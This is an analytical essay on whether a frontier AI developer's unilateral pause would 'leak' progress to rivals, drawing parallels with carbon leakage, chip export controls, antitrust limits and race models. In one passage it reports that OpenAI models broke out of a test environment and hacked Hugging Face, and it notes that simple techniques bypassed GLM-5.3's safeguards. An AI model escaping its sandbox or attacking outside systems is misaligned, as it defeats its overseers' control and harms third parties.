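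These figures depend heavily on which tests are used. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the leading open-weight model of June was about six months behind in general but only four months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may measure the gap better, because developers can prepare for public ones.

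Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. There might therefore be more than three months for a coordinated pause, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much more.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that short leads are a reason not to race. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and Abiri sees little sense in giving up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. A short lead limits what a developer can gain by rushing as well as what it can achieve by pausing.

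### Customers who switch

If one developer paused, its customers would have good alternatives. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled leading American models at tasks that involve working independently, at about half the running cost. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index and at 60% of the price.

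A customer who switches to an open-weight model doesn't necessarily pay the company that developed it, because other companies can run the model and sell access. A rival that keeps its model closed does receive the customer's money, but it also needs chips to serve that customer. If chips are scarce, it may have fewer left for research at first.

Suppose customers who would have paid the leader $10 billion during the six-month pause go elsewhere, and half of that money goes to the nearest rival. Serving them costs the rival half of what they pay, which leaves it $2.5 billion. If it would otherwise have spent $25 billion on research, it can now spend 10% more. If that makes its research 5% faster, it gains 0.3 months of progress over the pause. If the leader was three months ahead, the leakage rate is 0.3 divided by 3, or 10%.

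Nobody has measured the figures in this example. The last step is especially uncertain, because extra money helps a rival only if the rival was short of money.

### Investors and staff

Investment abroad responded more clearly to carbon prices than trade or emissions did. Investors might similarly move their money from a paused AI developer to a rival. But if the rival is short of chips or electricity, the extra money may only raise the price of these inputs.

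Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research on regulation and innovation that Abiri cites comes from environmental policy and may not apply to a pause. A company that has stopped training new models cannot promise investors a better product next year, as a company that follows safety rules still can.

Staff who leave take knowledge with them. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, judges in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the expertise in employees' heads is probably not enough for a company to compete if it has to abandon its models, data and chips. An employee who joins an established rival is better placed to use that knowledge, because the rival already has all three.

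Such knowledge would probably speed up the rival once rather than permanently. If the leader's former employees save the rival two weeks of experiments, the delay in the example falls from 3 months to about 2.5, a leakage rate of roughly 17%. A leader can avoid much of this leakage by keeping its researchers and moving them to safety work, as Irving proposes.

### Chips that others can use

Leakage through computing power is the closest counterpart to leakage through cheaper fuel. If one developer buys fewer chips, the price falls or the waiting list gets shorter, and other buyers get more. The earlier formula for a cut in oil demand, *es* ÷ (*h* + *es*), also works for chips. Suppose the elasticity of demand (*e*) is 0.5 and other buyers account for 80% of the market (*s* = 0.8). In the short run, chip factories can hardly change their output, so the elasticity of supply (*h*) might be 0.2.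 Other buyers would take up 67% of the chips that the developer gives up. If chipmakers have time to adjust and *h* rises to 1, they would take up only 29%, because factories would make fewer chips.

This leakage of chips does not necessarily lead to leakage of capability, because some buyers would use the chips to run existing models or for work unrelated to frontier AI. American export controls also stop Chinese developers from simply buying whatever an American company gives up.

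The chips that a developer gives up may still go directly to a competitor. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that much frontier training takes place in the data centres of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which partner with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that stops renting chips from Google returns them to a company that trains its own frontier models.

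None of this happens if the paused developer keeps its chips, whether it uses them for safety research, uses them to serve customers, or leaves them idle. Unused chip time can't be recovered, unlike oil left in the ground, which someone can burn later. The company that pauses therefore largely decides how much computing power leaks, at least for the chips it already controls.

### Moving abroad

A company that chooses to pause has no reason to relocate. It might want to if a government forced it to stop, but Redwood Research argues that the US government could prevent it from leaving. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models. The president can restrict chip exports under existing regulations, and can block transactions and freeze assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Neither step requires congressional approval.

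Redwood Research also thinks a company could not leave in secret, because a frontier company would need millions of chips and smugglers move only a few thousand at a time. A company that abandoned its American chips would struggle to replace them, because the US government could threaten manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. It would also lose its American investors, and major international banks would avoid it to protect their business in the United States.

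This argument is convincing for an existing American company that wants to leave against the government's will, particularly if the government ordered the pause. It is weaker for smaller countries, which have less control over chips and banks. It also hardly applies to foreign companies that might expand while American ones paused.

In 2023, few countries had the chips a frontier developer would need to relocate there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud providers that October and found Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training AI, in only two countries, the United States and the Netherlands. The survey left out companies' private data centres, and much has changed since. Relocation will become easier as other countries build large data centres.

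Companies can threaten to leave without meaning it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but it stayed. European manufacturers likewise relocated less because of carbon prices than they had predicted. Redwood Research points out that such threats become ineffective if governments know companies can't leave.

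Data centres are easier to place abroad than whole companies. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, examined whether carbon prices would drive AI computing out of Europe. Operators can quickly move some work over the internet to places with cheaper electricity, and can build their next data centres there.

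Schmid and colleagues nevertheless expect only moderate leakage. The AI industry is growing fast and can pass higher electricity costs on to customers, and data-protection rules and companies' own climate targets keep some work where it is. They warn that leakage could increase if places with dirty electricity end up with spare data centres. They base their conclusion mainly on economic reasoning, not on observed relocations.

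It also does not carry over to a pause. A carbon price raises the cost of one input, which a company may be able to pass on to its customers, while a ban on training stops the activity altogether. Work that would not move because of slightly more expensive electricity might well move if it would otherwise have to stop.

Singapore's policy was closer to a ban. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, partly because of how much electricity they use, and began accepting some applications in 2022. Developers have since built data centres on a large scale in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, where they can easily serve customers in Singapore.

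Some of that construction was probably leakage, like the extra electricity generated by gas-fired power stations outside the capped north-eastern American states. But Johor also has more land and cheaper power, and worldwide demand for AI data centres grew rapidly after Singapore began to relax its policy. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues did their survey in late 2023, Singapore still had five cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with AI chips and Malaysia had one. Much of Johor's growth is therefore likely to be replacement. In any case, a small state that limits construction can push data centre construction across a border without speeding up anyone's AI research.

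### Having nobody to copy

When a leading developer stops, its followers have less new research to copy and fewer new models to distil. They also lose time because the leader no longer shows them which new approaches work. One argument for pausing unilaterally is that followers who depend on this help would have to slow down, which would make leakage negative.

If the leader keeps selling its existing models during a pause, a rival that is three months behind can keep learning from them through distillation until it catches up. If the rival then works 10% slower for the remaining three months, it loses only 0.3 months, and leakage is −10% instead of −20%. The leader might slow the rival sooner by also withdrawing its best models or blocking suspicious users.

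Outsiders cannot see how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation, but the size of its gap behind the leader offers a clue. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and closed models improved a great deal between those dates. Followers that stay a few months behind an improving leader may be copying it. However, the gap would also stay similar if everyone benefited equally from better chips, published research and AI coding tools.

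The leading companies seem to depend less on one another's models than Chinese developers do. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity within weeks, when few outsiders had access to Mythos. A pause by Anthropic might therefore slow a Chinese developer more than OpenAI, although how long the pause would delay the frontier depends on OpenAI.

A rival's motives could also change. It might work harder because first place is within reach, or relax because nobody is ahead of it. Even a rival that slows down gains on a leader that has stopped. That matters to people who want careful developers to still be ahead when AI is more dangerous.

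### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, gives some evidence of how rivals behave when one developer holds back. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, describes the model as the first that could write sophisticated programs for breaking into computer systems entirely on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

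OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic published its safety documentation for Mythos Preview, R&D World reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the two models were about equally good at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defences. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI's model was generally available.

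Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting Mythos was pointless because freely available models had caught up. That was premature, since in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 only matched an Anthropic model from February.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer in August. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers it the open-weight model that reached the level of Mythos. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts it slightly lower, at 160 points, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. People who wanted such a model without effective safeguards therefore had to wait nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement.

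Rivals did not follow Anthropic's example at first. In June, OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse users' requests (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). By September, the company had become more cautious and decided to restrict the advanced hacking features of its Astra model (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

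Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and gave selected security partners access first (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). But according to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company also presented the model as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the most capable hacking models.

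These companies, like Anthropic, became more careful about who could use their models but kept developing them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5, a version with stricter limits, to the public. Anthropic had delayed the general release of a model this capable by only about two months.

The case is therefore poor evidence about leakage. Anthropic did not stop training, so its rivals had no pause to respond to. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it knew that Anthropic would hold back, so the release is an example of replacement. OpenAI's later caution may have resulted more from problems with its own models than from Anthropic's example.

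It is also impossible to tell when GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Z.ai might have distilled it and finished sooner, in which case holding Mythos Preview back caused negative leakage. But every competitor learned from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible, which may have encouraged some of them to build one. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, but it might have done that without the announcement.

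The delay could have been worthwhile even though others soon caught up, because defenders used it to find and fix flaws. Lambert doubts that the delay mattered so much, and argued in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. Lambert largely kept this view after researchers disclosed a wave of serious vulnerabilities later in October, but was more nervous about it.

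OpenAI has come closer to an actual pause. In August it suspended parts of its work on Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If a rival had worked 20% faster for those two weeks, it would have gained less than three days. Estimates of the gap between developers can differ by months depending on the test, so they are too imprecise to detect a gain that small.

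## Can leakage be reduced, and would the same remedies work for AI?

The European Union worried about leakage from the start but kept its carbon price. It gave vulnerable industries free permits, and since January 2026 it has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods. Economists also want more countries to join in pricing carbon. Each remedy addresses only some channels of leakage, so an AI version would help only if a pause would speed up rivals through a similar channel.

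### Bringing in more countries

Companies cannot escape a carbon price by moving production to a country that also has one. In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, leakage rates were nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions that a policy covered. Which countries join also matters. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Leonidas Paroussos and others in which leakage through the competitiveness channel falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort, because China has a large market and uses a lot of energy to make its goods.

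Leakage through fuel prices falls more slowly. With the elasticities used earlier, 31% of a cut in oil demand leaks when countries outside the policy use 90% of the world's oil, and 20% still leaks when they use half. Another study in the review therefore stresses the need to bring in countries that export fuel.

Cuts are hard to coordinate because a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those that cut very little. He proposed a club whose members price carbon and put a tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the goods are made.

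Suppose joining the club would cost a country $10 billion a year and bring it $2 billion in climate benefits. The country would be $8 billion better off staying out, but if the club's tariff on non-members would cost it $9 billion, it would do better to join. Nordhaus found that even small tariffs could hold together a large coalition that makes deep emissions cuts.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, used a model of world trade to compare such a club with ordinary border taxes on carbon. In the model, the best possible border taxes achieved only 3.4% of the cut in emissions that ideal global carbon pricing could achieve. A club achieved 33–68% of that cut, depending on whether the EU started the club alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China.

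The difference is large because a border tax covers only the carbon in traded goods, while a country that joins the club has to price carbon throughout its economy. In the model, every country joins, so none pays the tariff. A real club would have to convince outsiders that it would impose the tariff even though doing so would raise prices for its own consumers. It would also have to choose between high carbon taxes with few members and lower taxes with more, a trade-off that Bourany (2024) analyses.

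### Bringing in more AI developers

A wider coalition would help in AI too, but the order in which developers join matters more. A joint pause delays a capability only until the most advanced outsider reaches it. Suppose developers A, B, C and D would reach some capability in months 12, 13, 14 and 18, and that some of them pause for a year while the others keep to their plans.

| Who pauses | First to reach the capability | Delay |
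|---|---|---|
| A | B, in month 13 | 1 month |
| A and B | C, in month 14 | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D, in month 18 | 6 months |
| A, C and D | B, in month 13 | 1 month |
| All four | A, in month 24 | 12 months |

If B refuses, persuading C and D does not lengthen the delay, whereas a climate coalition that fails to recruit one large emitter still gains from every other country that joins. But to begin with, an AI coalition needs only the few developers near the front and the states that host them or control their chips.

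Anthropic has said that an agreement to pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Like a climate club, states that control advanced computing could put pressure on outsiders, in this case by denying them chips, cloud services or customers. But small penalties might not be enough. A country outside a climate club saves the cost of cutting its emissions, while a developer outside an AI pause might take the lead in a technology it expects to be worth trillions of dollars. Its chances of taking the lead improve as more rivals stop.

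### When a joint pause looks like a cartel

If European steelmakers agreed to make less steel, competition authorities would treat them as a cartel. They can all cut production under the emissions trading system because the law, rather than an agreement between them, makes emissions expensive. AI developers that arranged a pause among themselves would not have this protection.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause could be illegal in the US. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks much like an agreement to limit output.

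How risky a pause is depends on its design. Felstead considers several versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products.
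- If the companies sign a formal pact, a court might condemn it without considering the reasons for it.

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that an agreement exists. Anthropic's published promises, some of which depend on what its competitors do, fall between a private decision and an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products. But the developers would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

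In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. If courts accepted that theory, even companies that had signed nothing would be at risk. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

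Felstead's preferred solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He also considers this the least likely solution in the near term. A pause required by law would be more like a carbon cap and would have the same weakness, since foreign rivals could carry on.

### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, or CBAM, is meant to make foreign producers pay the same for their carbon emissions as European ones. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. ICAP, a partnership of governments with an interest in carbon markets, explains how it works in *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*. Companies that import at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and hand over a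 certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but the EU will start selling certificates in February 2027, and importers have until the end of September 2027 to hand over the first ones.

Certificates cost the same as European permits on average. For the first quarter of 2026, the price was €75.36 per tonne, according to S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026). Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad, which gives other governments a reason to introduce one and keep the revenue.

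For now, most importers pay much less than the full price because European producers still receive free permits, and the EU reduces the charge to match. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and European steelworks get free permits for 1.365 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The importer needs certificates for the remaining 0.635 tonnes, which cost about €48. Without the free permits, the importer would pay about €151.

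If the EU charges for imported steel but not for steel parts, a manufacturer can avoid the charge by making the parts abroad. In a provisional deal on 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The Council and the Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) notes that the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". This may encourage industries to lobby for exemptions.

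Exports are a bigger gap. A German steelworks that sells to Brazil pays for its carbon, while its competitors there may not, and a charge on imports into Europe doesn't help it compete with them. Protection may matter most here, since Misch and Wingender found that higher energy prices affected exports much more than imports. The European Commission has proposed a temporary fund, financed with a quarter of the charge's revenue in 2028 and 2029, mainly to support companies that export a lot, which would have to invest in cleaner production in return.

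In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, so a policy that would otherwise leak 27% would leak about 19%. Much of the remaining leakage occurs through fuel prices, and border charges do not affect that part.

This result is compatible with the 3.4% that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found, because a border charge can protect much of a cut Europe has already decided to make and still do little to produce cuts elsewhere.

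### Rules for every model on the market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already resembles a border charge. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, so a foreign developer cannot win European customers by skipping these precautions.

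A similar rule could protect a developer that pauses. In an earlier example, customers who left the paused company gave its rival enough money to cause a capability leakage of 10%. Suppose half that spending came from countries that banned any new model trained beyond the pause's limits. The rival would then gain only half as much, and leakage would fall to 5%.

The rule would not reduce leakage through other channels. A rival that hires the paused company's researchers or rents its chips gains just as much from them even if it cannot sell its next model in Europe. The rival can also sell that model elsewhere, so the rule has the same gap as a border charge that leaves out exports.

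Imported steel has to cross the border, but an AI model can have important effects before it is sold anywhere. A developer might use a new model only inside the company, to speed up its own research. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. If the danger begins when a capability first exists, a rule about sales comes too late to prevent it, although the rule does make the capability less profitable to develop.

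Open-weight models are also hard to restrict because regulators can stop European companies from offering a model as a service, but can't stop people from using copies they have downloaded. A ban may also cost the developer little if other companies were earning most of the revenue from its model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported. They were concerned about security, and unlike a border charge, their proposal excludes models by origin instead of holding all models to the same standard.

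Any such rule also depends on information from abroad. A regulator can test a finished model but may not be able to tell how much computing power went into it. The EU has the same problem with imported steel, so it assumes high emissions when an importer has no reliable figures. It adds 10% to most of these default values in 2026 and 30% from 2028, so that honest reporting is usually cheaper. An AI regulator could likewise treat a model as exceeding the limit unless its developer proved otherwise.

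### Free permits and rebates

Free permits are an older remedy for leakage. If a company receives them in proportion to its output, they work like a rebate. Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a permit to emit one tonne costs €75. Each extra tonne of steel then costs €150 in permits. If the steelworks gets 1.6 free permits per tonne of steel, that cost falls to €30, so it is less likely to lose orders to foreign competitors.

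The steelmaker still has a reason to become cleaner, since emitting 0.1 tonnes less saves €7.50 either way. But the price of steel no longer reflects most of the carbon, so builders have less reason to use less steel or to choose timber. Keeping production cheap both protects against leakage and weakens the incentive for builders.

Chen and colleagues found that such rebates lowered modelled leakage by about 6.5 percentage points. The result was not statistically significant, partly because only about a tenth of the estimates included a rebate. Like border charges, rebates do not reduce leakage through cheaper fuel.

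Free permits have been hard to withdraw. The EU planned to phase them out by 2034 in industries covered by the border charge, since those industries would no longer need both protections. In July 2026, the Commission proposed keeping some of them until 2038. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the Commission also wanted the cap on total emissions to fall more slowly after 2030. In November, governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed to give vulnerable industries about 121 million free permits between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026).

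In return, the Commission's proposal would require companies to invest at least as much in Europe as their free permits are worth. Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, doubts that this would be enough in its fact sheet *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). A company would receive 80% of its permits once regulators had approved its plan, and in most cases it would lose only the remaining 20% if it never made the investment.

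The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a less careful rival's release is like a free permit, because it relieves the company of a burden that the rival does not carry. But a steelworks with free permits still saves money by emitting less, whereas a company that drops a safeguard gives up some of the protection.

A rebate for a paused developer would be a better equivalent. A government could buy services that run on the company's existing models, or pay for safety research, so that the company could keep its staff and chips. This would reduce leakage through people and computing power, which market rules don't address. The company might then define its pause loosely to keep receiving the money, so the government should pay most of it only after inspectors have confirmed that training has stopped, whereas the EU's proposal would pay most of it beforehand.

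### Permits for computing power

Rebates and free permits would have a closer counterpart in AI if governments priced AI development as they price carbon. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the computing power that developers may use for high-stakes training. Developers would buy permits and could trade them. The number each developer needed would depend on how safe independent evaluators judged it to be.

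Suppose two developers each want to use 100 units of computing power, and each permit costs $1 million. Evaluators give the safer developer a multiplier of 0.8 and the other a multiplier of 1.5. The safer developer then needs 80 permits and the other needs 150, so the less safe developer pays $70 million more for the same amount of computing power. It can reduce that bill by improving its safeguards.

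If regulators gave developers some permits for free because foreign rivals paid nothing, developers could still have an incentive to improve their safeguards, since they could sell the permits they no longer needed. This is an advantage over relaxing the safety rules when a competitor ignores them.

Computing power is easy to measure, but Christoph acknowledges that it is not the same as harm. Developers might also split training into smaller runs to stay below the threshold. And because better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing power, the cap would have to shrink to hold capabilities steady, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does not become more potent as furnaces improve.

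A cap in one country would leak as well. Developers could train in data centres abroad, and the chips they no longer used at home might go to foreign competitors. Christoph suggests that countries could recognise one another's audits and use revenue from permits to help poorer countries build their own capacity to inspect. That would make joining cheaper, but the proposal does not penalise countries that stay out.

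### Limiting what rivals can buy

The United States restrains its rivals more directly by limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The equivalent in carbon policy would be for Europe to stop other countries from buying coal, which no climate coalition has tried.

The closest parallel is the economist Bård Harstad's 2012 proposal that a coalition buy foreign fuel deposits and leave them in the ground, so that other producers are less able to pump more when the coalition withholds its own fuel. With the numbers used earlier, a cut in oil supply leaks 64%, but it would leak only 26% if the elasticity of foreign supply fell from 1 to 0.2. The same change would raise leakage from a cut in demand from 31% to 69%, so the coalition would have to rely on withholding fuel. But the owners of those deposits would sell voluntarily and be paid, whereas China has not agreed to do without American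 chips.

Chinese developers got around the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

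That could matter a great deal for a joint American pause. In the earlier example, a six-month pause by a leader three months ahead delayed the frontier by only three months. If the American companies together are the leader, and a chip shortage halves the nearest Chinese developer's pace, that developer makes only three months of progress during the pause. It catches up with the Americans only as the pause ends, so the frontier is delayed by the full six months.

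This is probably too optimistic. Longer gaps between releases may not halve progress, because each release might be a bigger step. Moonshot was also describing a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licences and some companies will look for new ways around it. Over several years, the controls may give Chinese companies more reason to design and buy Chinese chips, which would make later restrictions less effective.

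Chip controls also don't help an American company that pauses alone, because its closest rivals are American. The controls help only after those rivals have joined the pause or the government has stopped them.

Unlike a border charge, the chip controls restrain rivals whatever the leader does. A government can use the time they gain for safety research or to extend its lead, and American officials have mostly defended them as a way to stay ahead of China. A climate club's tariff ends when a country joins, but a Chinese developer that agreed to slow down would still be unable to buy the chips, so the controls give it no reason to agree. The United States could change that by offering to relax the controls for developers that joined a verified pause, but this would give its main competitor the means to catch up if the agreement collapsed.

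## Where does the comparison with carbon break down?

No climate coalition restrains its rivals the way the United States does with chip controls. AI also differs from carbon in several other ways, some of which weaken the case for holding back alone and some of which strengthen it. For example, the case is stronger because rivals may slow down when a leading developer does, which the carbon comparison would not lead anyone to expect.

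### Does the danger add up?

Carbon dioxide from every source adds to one total, so a cut by any country helps no matter how much the others emit. Economists who model AI races disagree about whether the danger from AI adds up in the same way.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that it does. In its main scenario, three equally advanced companies race, and each contributes a third of the danger. Together they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. If one company almost stops its research and the others carry on as before, the paper's formula gives a risk of about 61%.

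*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that the risk depends only on the most capable system and on how far it is ahead of safety research. If three companies have equally capable systems and one company stops, the risk stays the same, because the other two systems are just as capable.

Each assumption suits a different danger. If the danger is that a company will lose control of a system while developing it, every company developing such systems adds another chance of an accident. The risk that someone will use a new capability to seize power depends mostly on which company develops it first and what kind of company that is. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the danger from a powerful model may depend on who controls it. To the extent that the risk depends on the most capable system, a company with close rivals achieves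 less by stopping alone than a country does by cutting its emissions.

Restraint should be easier to agree on in AI than in carbon emissions, because only a few companies train frontier models. Nobody could arrange an agreement among a billion drivers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a lot at stake together.

### Postponing instead of cutting

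Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, so a country that leaves its oil in the ground this year and burns it next year has achieved very little. A pause in AI development is also only a delay, but it can be worthwhile because researchers may use the time to make the eventual system safer.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. During a pause, no company moves to a stronger model, but the models already in use remain dangerous. If safety researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only add months of exposure to those models, and moving to a stronger one afterward would be just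 as dangerous.

In Gan's scenario, the usual amount of safety research halves the danger about every eight months. A company that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve it every 2.9 months. Gan chose these rates to make a one-year pause cut the 75% risk to 40%, so they are assumptions and provide no evidence that safety research works this well.

Computing power also keeps growing during a pause. Gan assumes that it quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. A less patient company could use all its computing power to catch up, and the pause would then achieve less than it seemed to.

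Safety research done during a pause can be useful even if the pause doesn't delay dangerous capabilities. Suppose Company A pauses and Company B speeds up so much that it reaches a dangerous capability on the date A would have. Capability leakage is then 100%. But if A spent its pause on safety research and published the results, B's system may still be less dangerous, much as clean technology can spread from a country whose emission cuts leak.

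### Checking what a rival has done

An agreement to pause AI development is harder to check than one to cut carbon emissions, because inspectors can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, while AI capability has no agreed unit. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies are less likely to keep to a safe pace if they can hide new models from each other before release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

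An agreement to pause also gets weaker with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that have both paused, one of them six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of both adding chips, it would need less than six. That leaves the other country less time to notice and respond, so inspections have to become more thorough. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth the cost of inspections after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if they cost half as much.

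An emissions treaty does not have this problem, because a government that breaks its promise after ten years cannot undo all its earlier cuts in a few months. This difference weakens the case for relying on a long joint pause, though it matters less for a short one.

### How careful can a leader afford to be?

In the models of climate policy described earlier, one country's extra cut gives other countries a reason to cut less. AI companies, by contrast, have a reason to hurry because somebody else might develop the technology first.

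*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. The teams' enmity towards one another ranges from 0, if they do not mind who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

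If the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled team wins and is only as careful as its lead allows:

leader's care = lead in skill ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity fell to 0.5, the leader could be twice as careful, and the risk would fall to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what happens if the leader drops out, but their formula can be used to work it out. The table assumes three teams and an enmity of 1.

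| Skill of the three teams | Risk if all three race | Risk if the leader drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 | 50% | 90% |

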